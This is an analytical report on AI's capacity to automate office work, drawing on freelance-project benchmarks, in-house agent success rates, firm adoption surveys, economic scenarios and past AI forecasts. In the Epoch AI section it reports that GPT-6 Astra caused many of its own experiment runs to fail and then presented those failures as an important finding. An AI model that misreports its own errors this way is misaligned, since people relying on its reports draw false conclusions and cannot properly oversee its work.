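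An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and works alone. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if most of them think that the AI's work fulfils the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which is less reassuring than it sounds because AI failed nearly every project in the first round. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would have agreed 95% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every piece of AI work that the judges had marked as successful, which is more reassuring.

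In October 2025, the best agent automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Judges found that 46% of the AI submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Less than eight months later, the best rate was about six times as high, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center, a non-profit research group, runs the index with the company Scale AI.

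| AI | Setup | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Original | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent program | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | New | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | New | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | New | 15.8% | 38 |

The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%, later corrected to 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that judges could score only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, so the correction matters little.

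Reports from November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2's rate at 41.3%, which would be 99 projects. Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI still needs to confirm that figure, so 15.8% is the safer number to use.

The rise from 4.2% to 15.8% is too large to be luck, because with 240 projects the 95% ranges are roughly 2–8% and 12–21%, which don't overlap. But the center changed the setup and the models at the same time, so we don't know how much of the rise came from each. In the new setup, an agent can work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticises its work until it is good enough or the budget runs out. The center says this criticism improves the results.

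The gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is better evidence that the models themselves improved, because both ran in the same kind of setup. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 costs more per word, and the center set both limits so that most projects would finish within them. For claim A, gains from better software also count, since an employer can use the same software. Those gains may be harder to repeat, because a developer can add a missing critic only once.

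The automation rate alone doesn't establish whether using the AI saves money. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancer. The true figure is lower because most projects cost less than the limit. At an automation rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to about $363 per accepted project, and a client who can recognise a bad result quickly could save money by trying the AI first.

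### What the index implies for claim A

Claim A weights projects by the hours they take, which would have made AI's record in 2025 look even worse. The six projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000, or 1.2%. But the newer models' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer, so the share of hours they can automate should be close to the share of projects.

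Longer software tasks are harder for AI, but the RLI shows no such pattern across design, audio, video and data work. AI can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet it can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly. This is a problem for forecasts that apply METR's time horizon to office work in general. It also means that the earlier illustration, in which each doubling of task length brought another 6% of office work within reach, doesn't describe this kind of work well.

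A rough extrapolation has to use the automation rate itself. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in under eight months, from 1:39 to about 1:5. At that pace, the rate would pass 50% in early 2027, and a rate of 41.3% in late 2026 would roughly fit the trend. The projected dates are not very reliable, because the extrapolation starts with six successes in a weaker setup and ends with 38 in a stronger one. Still, it shows that a rate of 15.8% in mid-2026 is compatible with a rate above 50% by the end of 2028.

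Even an automation rate above 50% wouldn't fully establish claim A. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring and other work that involves talking to the client, along with jobs that need a team, such as project management. AI could therefore do well on the index and still be poor at much of what office employees do. However, many of the projects require AI to inspect images, sound or 3D models, which it does less well than text, so a sample with more written work such as contracts and fewer floor plans might give a higher rate. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a review of the benchmark, rates it "Not enough info".

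### Shorter tasks and the problem of grading

AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's blind comparison with professionals, than on the Remote Labor Index (RLI). By September 2025, the best model had nearly caught up with the professionals on GDPval. A month later, the best agent on the RLI completed six of 240 projects.

Both results can be right. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval covers particular kinds of tasks that many occupations share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. An architect's office does a lot of this work, but its clients pay for a finished set of drawings. GDPval is therefore a better guide to how much AI can help an employee, while the RLI better shows whether AI can do a whole project on its own.

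A benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, falls between the two. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about one in four assignments from working professionals. Yiyou Sun, one of the benchmark's main developers, said the team built it to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried grading the RLI with an AI judge that opens and inspects the project files. The center adjusted the judge until its scores for older models matched the human ones, then used it on two new models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.3% and 8.3%.

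One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge who looks only at the picture will miss the flaws in the 3D model, and AI judges are often bad at operating the software needed to inspect it.

The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so AI grading can show which model is better while greatly exaggerating how much work the models can do. The same caution applies to GDPval scores from OpenAI's automated grader, which agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with one another.

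### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, the institute behind the ECI, has tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

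Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the requirements on the checklist that Epoch AI would use for an employee. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. The work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

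The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who trusted Astra's report would have drawn a false conclusion, and finding the mistake required checking how Astra had set up the experiment.

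Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that in another test in November, none of the six models, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard for employees.

These tests are realistic, but 11 tasks at one research institute can't represent office work in general. The standard is also strict, since managers often revise human drafts too. A draft that fails the test may still save an employee several hours.

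The choice of tasks can also hide progress. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and the institute now partly automates this step in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has learned to do, AI could go on failing the test while taking over more and more of the staff's work.

AI's weakness at operating ordinary software may also shrink quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that AI models had trouble winning the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at all, but six months later the best ones won more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. The game requires long sequences of decisions and accurate clicks. But it has clearer rules than office work, and the models already had a lot of information about it.

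### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that use AI heavily can measure how well it does tasks their employees need done. In data OpenAI published in September 2026, agents still needed human help on more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

In November, OpenAI updated these figures with a longer series. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

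Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives average success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

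An ordinary office might get worse results than OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers know how to work with agents, and much of their work is programming, which AI is unusually good at. They also use AI on a scale that few employers would pay for. In October the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that employees may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents during the year as the models improved. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even without better models. If they handed over harder tasks of the same length, the success rate would understate the improvement. We can't tell from the success rates alone which effect was larger.

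Google DeepMind published similar data when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark charts badly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on the METR trend.

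The 16-minute figure is Naam's, not OpenAI's. He raised the original figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. This adjustment favours AI, so the gap at OpenAI would be larger without it.

The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate. Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons, and the resulting horizons are longer than the four hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own tasks. An error in the conversion would change the gap.

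A bigger difficulty is that the two sides measure human time differently. METR's times come from skilled people who don't know the project, while OpenAI's estimates concern work in a familiar setting. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. The full factor of ten would shrink the gaps to about 3.3 and 4.1 times, or around two doublings. That is a delay of seven or eight months if horizons double every four months, or 12 to 14 months if they double every seven.

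This helps explain the gap, but it doesn't make AI more useful to an employer. A firm that wants to replace experienced staff has to compare AI with them, not with a newcomer. For that firm, the relevant gap is the full 33 to 41 times, measured in an insider's time. That means a delay of about 20 months at the faster pace and about three years at the slower one.

Naam's finding of slow growth depends on using an 80% success rate. We can check this by fitting METR's success curve to OpenAI's published figures. Two success rates are enough to calculate the curve's two constants, the 50% horizon and b, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, b is 1.0 in March and 0.66 in October, and the horizons are as follows.

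| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The October figure happens to match Naam's 16 minutes, although this calculation includes no adjustment. The 80% results are much less certain than the 50% results because they come from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in either group.

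The 80% result may be weak partly because some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request or a missing file. Suppose a tenth of all tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must succeed on 89% of the rest. With b at 0.66, this makes the 80% horizon just over a third as long, even though the agent's ability is the same. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the horizon is about an eighth as long. The 80% horizon therefore depends strongly on the adjustment for impossible tasks, which is hard to get right.

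Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of task an employee can hand over without checking the work. His evidence for slow progress is weaker. Success on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months, a gain that the 80% horizon alone would not have shown.

### How small error rates add up

Many jobs consist of steps that depend on one another. Suppose an AI closes a company's monthly accounts in 12 steps, such as matching payments to invoices, converting currencies and calculating tax. A mistake in any step makes the result wrong. If the AI gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that the accounts are correct is

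0.95^12 ≈ 54%

The AI can do each step well when tested on it separately, but the company's accounts will still be wrong nearly every second month, so an accountant has to check them. If the AI catches four out of five of its own mistakes, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole process 89% of the time. That would be a large improvement, but the accounts would still be wrong more than once a year.

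A single document can fail in the same way if it has to meet many requirements. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test by the company Artificial Analysis with 91 tasks based on thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and other files. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. The better models usually met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

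If each task had 20 independent requirements, an AI that met 84% of them would produce a perfect result about 3% of the time. Raising the 84% to 97% would increase that share to 54%. Real errors aren't independent, since an AI that misunderstands a task will get many things wrong at once. But the example shows how a fairly modest improvement can make an AI useful for unsupervised work when it had seemed useless before. The number of tasks that AI can do alone could therefore increase rapidly after scores like Epoch AI's 65%.

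### Why a person can remain the bottleneck

Even if an AI does most of a job's tasks perfectly, a person still has to do the rest. An architect might spend 20 hours on each house extension, 16 on the drawings and four on visiting the site and agreeing the design with the client. In a 40-hour week she completes two. If an AI takes over all the drawing and she spends four hours checking its work, each project takes eight hours of her time and she can complete five a week.

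If s is the share of her time that the AI takes over and v is the time she spends checking, as a share of the original total, her output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + v)

Here s is 0.8 and v is 0.2, so the multiple is 2.5. Better AI could cut the checking to one hour per project, which would let her complete eight projects a week. With no checking she would complete ten, the maximum no matter how fast the AI draws, because each project still needs four hours with the site and the client. If the local planning office can approve only six projects a week, any she completes beyond that will wait in a queue.

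The AI now does 80% of the architect's former work, far more than the quarter that claim B requires. But the firm needs an architect for every project. Whether it needs as many architects as before depends on how many extensions people want and how many the planning office can approve.

OpenAI's experience fits this pattern. By October, its agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. But when OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The researchers were guessing about a hypothetical trade, but this figure is close to the effect of AI on research speed that METR's results imply for Anthropic.

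According to the same Russian article, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024. Agents' working time has increased elevenfold, but the rate of progress has not yet increased nearly as much. Some of the benefit may come later, because research takes time to reach a finished model.

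OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one of them doubted that this would last. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they become a larger share of the researchers' work. The researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning.

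Checking can become the bottleneck too. An entrepreneurship professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing asked Claude Fable 5.2 to find an open research question and write a paper on it. He spent less than an hour on a project that he thinks would have taken a person months. The paper was 182 pages long because the AI had responded to every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Nobody had fully checked the results, and reading such a paper closely could easily take longer than commissioning it.

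He also asked Fable 5.2 to set up a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model compared 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues. He stopped the experiment before the AI could run the business, partly because he feared it would charge customers for a service that wasn't good enough. He thought a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt.

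## How fast firms adopt AI and jobs change

AI that can do a task changes little in an office until the firm gives it the task and rearranges the work around it. Firms took decades to do this with earlier technologies, but under claim B, that AI will do a quarter of today's office work by the end of 2029, they would have only three years. Many firms already use AI for some of their work, but it still does only a few percent of office work. Its clearest possible effect on jobs so far is among workers in their early twenties.

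### How factories switched to electric motors

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of slow adoption. An electric motor probably first drove factory machines in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). In 1899, motors still supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, and David (1990) estimated that they took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. That is about 36 years from first use to half. Personal computers spread faster, with about half of American workers using a computer at work 20 years after the first mass-market models appeared in 1977.

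Owners were slow partly because replacing the engine was easier than the steps that followed. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long steel shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shaft, which turned all day even if only one of them was running. According to Devine, many early users of electricity replaced the engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts.

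Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one department without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that scrapping an old one that still worked wasn't profitable. Electricity from the large utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

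For some three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Electricity was only part of the reason for the faster growth. The end of mass immigration from Europe had also made labour much more expensive, which David and Wright argue pushed firms to reorganise at the same time.

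Reorganisation can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 employees off their usual work for a year to redesign how it operates. Its measured output per employee falls by 10%, because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. The new way of working might then raise output per employee to 20% above the original level. Economists call this fall and later rise a productivity J-curve. Weak productivity figures in 2027 could therefore be compatible with large gains later, but people could also use the J-curve to excuse a technology that never raises productivity.

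Using a chatbot to draft emails is like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor but keeping the shafts that carried power to the machines. Handing whole tasks to agents is closer to building a new factory designed for electric motors.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from about a tenth to nearly nine-tenths, mostly because researchers ask different people different questions.

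The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that 11% had in late 2025, weighted by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 employees counts a hundred times as much as one with ten. The bureau has since broadened the question to cover AI in any business function. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 on the newer measure, or 32% weighted by employment. Because the question changed, the increase from 11% to 32% is weak evidence that AI use grew.

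Executives give much higher figures. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises a survey of about 6,000 firms in four countries, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. In the US, 78% of the firms used some kind of AI, a category that includes older machine learning for data processing. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024. These owners had chosen to take a business course, so they are hardly typical. Even so, The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

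| Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, old Census question, late 2025 | Producing goods or services | 11%, weighted by employment |
| US firms, broader Census question, late 2025 | Any business function | 18%, or 32% weighted by employment |
| US executives, around the end of 2025 | Any AI technology | 78% |
| Goldman Sachs programme graduates, August 2026 | Any use | 86% |
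| The same graduates | Full integration into core operations | 15% |

None of these figures measures how much work AI does. A firm counts as a user whether AI writes one advertisement a month or answers every customer. In the four-country survey, executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was used for about 2.2% of the work in what they call cognitive occupations in mid-2026. Tasks with significant AI use took up about 22% of working time in those occupations, and they assume that people used AI about one time in ten when they did those tasks. The estimate is rough and probably somewhat low, because the 22% comes from Claude conversations in late 2025 and gives only half weight to tasks where AI merely assists. But it would have to be about ten times too low for claim B to be close to true already.

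Adoption also seemed to stall in 2025. Mint cites a survey in which the share of working-age Americans who used generative AI every day at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% in the year to August 2025. In another survey, the share who used it at work at all fell from 46% in June to 37% in September, a drop so steep that it is probably noise. But klementoninvesting's *High hopes* reports that use among British firms rose from 61% to 71% in about a year. All these figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about how firms are responding to those agents.

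### Why revenue can grow faster than adoption

AI companies can earn far more without gaining a single customer, because

revenue = number of customers × spending per customer

and spending per customer varies enormously. Of the small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who use AI, 73% use free tools or spend less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), and only 18% use agents. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost about $50,000 a month, as much as 500 small firms would pay at $100 each. In a count of firms that use AI, the elevenfold increase in those agents' running time wouldn't show up at all.

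Mint cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI would have to bring in about $650 billion a year to justify big technology companies' planned investment up to 2030, about 13 times the roughly $50 billion a year it brought in as of late 2025. If the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 100%, and new users spent as much as current ones, revenue from American firms would grow less than sixfold. Most of the firms that have yet to adopt AI are small, so the actual increase would be lower. The rest has to come from customers using AI much more or from higher prices.

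Revenue is therefore a better, though imperfect, guide to claim B than the share of firms. It includes payments for AI used at home, for experiments that firms later abandon, and for agents that do work nobody would have paid a person to do.

### From more code to more software

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so their work gives early evidence of how much speeding up a task adds to final output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of when developers used AI with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of code changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

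Finished releases rose by only about 30%. The gap between code written and software released was even larger for conversational assistants, which increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%, according to Quartz (2026). In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They explain this with human bottlenecks, since more code is a poor substitute for deciding what to build, reviewing it and releasing it. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a standard production function with that elasticity,

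output = (s · A^(−3) + (1 − s) · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of coding, H is the amount of other human work, and both are 1 before AI. The weight s is the importance of coding. If coding rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, a weight of 0.57 gives the observed 30% increase in releases. With that weight and the same H, unlimited coding would raise releases by only 33%. If coding stayed at 2.8 and H rose by 10%, releases would be 42% above their pre-AI level.

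So another generation of coding tools might add almost nothing, while a firm that speeds up its reviews could gain a lot. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company that had ordered its developers to double their output, suggests how this can happen. It reports that AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests, the packages of changes that developers submit for approval. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

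The company coped mostly by letting more code through without human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the number of pull requests also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI-written changes were just as likely to be accepted as other changes, although they took 20% longer from first human review to approval.

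This is an example of claim B happening quickly in one department. But acceptance is a weak test of quality when fewer people are checking, and the numbers don't measure whether customers got better software.

Across the economy, 89% of firms in the four-country survey said AI had not affected their productivity in the previous three years, and the average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%. American executives expected a gain of 2.3% over the next three years. Claim C's test requires productivity to grow at twice its usual rate for two years, which would take a much larger gain.

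### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records for millions of workers up to June 2026 from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. For example, if the number of young people in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, the number in the most exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to 89. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

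The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. A survey of small businesses fits this pattern. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that firms responding to AI were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay somebody off, and skipped hires mostly hurt people who don't have a job yet.

Remote work could produce much the same pattern. People can do many exposed jobs, such as programming, from home. But beginners learn less when their colleagues are elsewhere, so firms with remote staff may prefer experienced applicants. Comparing remote jobs that AI hardly affects with exposed jobs that people do on site would help separate the two causes. Remote work spread mainly in 2020, so by itself it doesn't easily explain a gap that was still widening in 2026. But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford,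 cites studies in which hiring of young people in exposed jobs weakened from 2022 in both the US and Britain. ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so any decline before then must have another cause.

Even if AI explains the whole gap, the gap is far too small to meet claim C's employment test, which requires a relative fall of 10% across all ages. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up a tenth of employees in those occupations, a 19% gap among them would lower total employment there by only about 2%.

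Unemployment figures also show no large effect from AI. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they would clearly see a rise in unemployment from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of occupations, and Fortune (2026) reported that no such rise had occurred. In July, Anthropic's head of economics still saw no material rise in unemployment from AI, according to Lichtenberg.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

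In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues modelled what three different paths for AI would do to the American economy by the start of 2030. They attach no probabilities to the paths. The occupations they count as cognitive employ 62% of workers, including nearly everyone who works in an office as well as teachers, nurses and sales staff. The first two rows of the table follow from the paper's assumptions, and the rest are its results.

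| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Cognitive work done by AI alone | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Claim B's threshold of a quarter lies between the substantial and extreme scenarios. Claim C is closer to the substantial scenario, in which cognitive employment falls by about 8% relative to employment in other occupations, which grows by 4.6%. That is just short of the 10% fall that claim C requires, but employment in the most exposed office jobs would presumably fall further than the average. GDP growth of 5.4% could also satisfy the productivity test if growth was nearly as high the year before.

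In the extreme scenario, AI's share of cognitive work would have to grow more than twenty times as fast as it has so far. The share rose from almost nothing at the launch of ChatGPT to 2.2% in mid-2026, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. Reaching 48% by 2030 would require 13 points a year.

That comparison is too harsh if use grows exponentially. To go from 2.2% to 48% in three and a half years, use would have to double about every nine and a half months. METR's time horizons and the running time of OpenAI's agents have both doubled more than twice as fast. It is unclear whether ordinary firms can sustain the nine-and-a-half-month pace until AI does half of the work.

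The extreme scenario requires cognitive employment to fall by 6.7% a year. Since ChatGPT appeared, employment among young workers in exposed jobs has fallen by almost 6% a year relative to their peers. Something similar would have to happen to all cognitive workers, including experienced ones, who so far show no comparable gap.

The job losses also depend on how quickly wages adjust. If wages in the extreme scenario could fall freely, cognitive employment would shrink by only 1.3%, but pay in those occupations would be 42% lower than without AI. Claim C's employment test would then fail to detect severe harm to office workers, because nearly all of them would keep their jobs.

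According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some outside economists who read a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already showed, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up research. Nearly all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so the quiet labour market of 2026 is compatible with any of them. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which one is under way.

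### Whether AI can spread faster than electricity

People who expect rapid automation can reply that the history of electric motors is a poor guide, because AI needs no new equipment in the office and can help with its own installation. The reply is a strong one, because the cost of replacing working factories was a main reason for the long delay, and a law firm can use an AI agent without replacing its building. AI companies need expensive data centers, but a few large firms can build those for everyone.

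One way to compare adoption speeds is by growth in the odds, the share that has switched divided by the share that hasn't. The odds grow at a constant rate along a logistic curve. For electric motors, they grew by about 16% a year between 1899 and 1919. In Anthropic's scenarios, the odds that people use AI for a task it can help with grow by 26% a year in the modest case, 67% in the substantial case and 110% in the extreme one. Even in the modest scenario, where AI hardly matters for the economy, it spreads faster than electric motors did. Someone who accepts the reply in full could still expect claim B to fail.

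AI can do part of the installation work. An agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's accounts, sort old files into a usable form, and teach employees to use it. This would help with some of the obstacles firms report, since 77% of the owners in the Goldman Sachs survey said they would benefit from more training and resources. The company that ordered its developers to double their output also had AI review code to relieve the bottleneck that AI had created.

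But that company had to decide which code it could release without a person reading it. Hospitals and accounting firms have to make similar decisions about work for which they are legally responsible, and AI can advise them but can't take over their liability. Among small-business owners who use AI, 74% have no formal policy on how employees may use it. A firm can write a policy in an afternoon, but it may need a full tax year to find out whether it can safely let an agent file tax returns unchecked, however good the agent is.

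New firms could avoid some of this delay, much as new factories made the best use of electric motors. PYMNTS found that 57% of small businesses with growing revenue used AI frequently, compared with 29% of those with flat revenue, although successful firms may have more money to try things. An accounting firm founded in 2027 could organise all its work around agents from the first day. But such firms would have to take a large share of the market from established ones within about two years to make much difference to claim B, and many clients rarely change accountants.

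## How forecasts about AI have fared and what forecasters now expect

Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress in AI. Some researchers expected machines to take over human work decades before they could, while forecasters have given very low odds to test results that AI systems then achieved by the forecast date. The forecasts that matter most for office work over the next few years have not resolved yet, but enough time has passed to compare several of them with events.

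### Forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 no computer could hold an ordinary conversation. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can) would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) each predicted that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, so their forecasts are still open.

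*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when AI would reach human level. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions were much like older ones that had already failed.

This is a good reason to distrust a date given without a method. It applies less to forecasts that extend a measured trend, and few of those existed for AI in 2012. A forecast of two or three years also doesn't fit the pattern, and the forecaster will be proved right or wrong much sooner.

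Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Software did become good at finding many conditions in scans, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

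A more recent example is from the spring of 2025, when people excited by METR's time horizons predicted on social media that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks that take more than an hour. Marcus and Davis dismissed this prediction at the time, and they were right. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 23% of the company's research tasks of two to four hours.

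### Forecasts that came too late

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but by that date the best model solved 50%, close to what they had expected for 2025.

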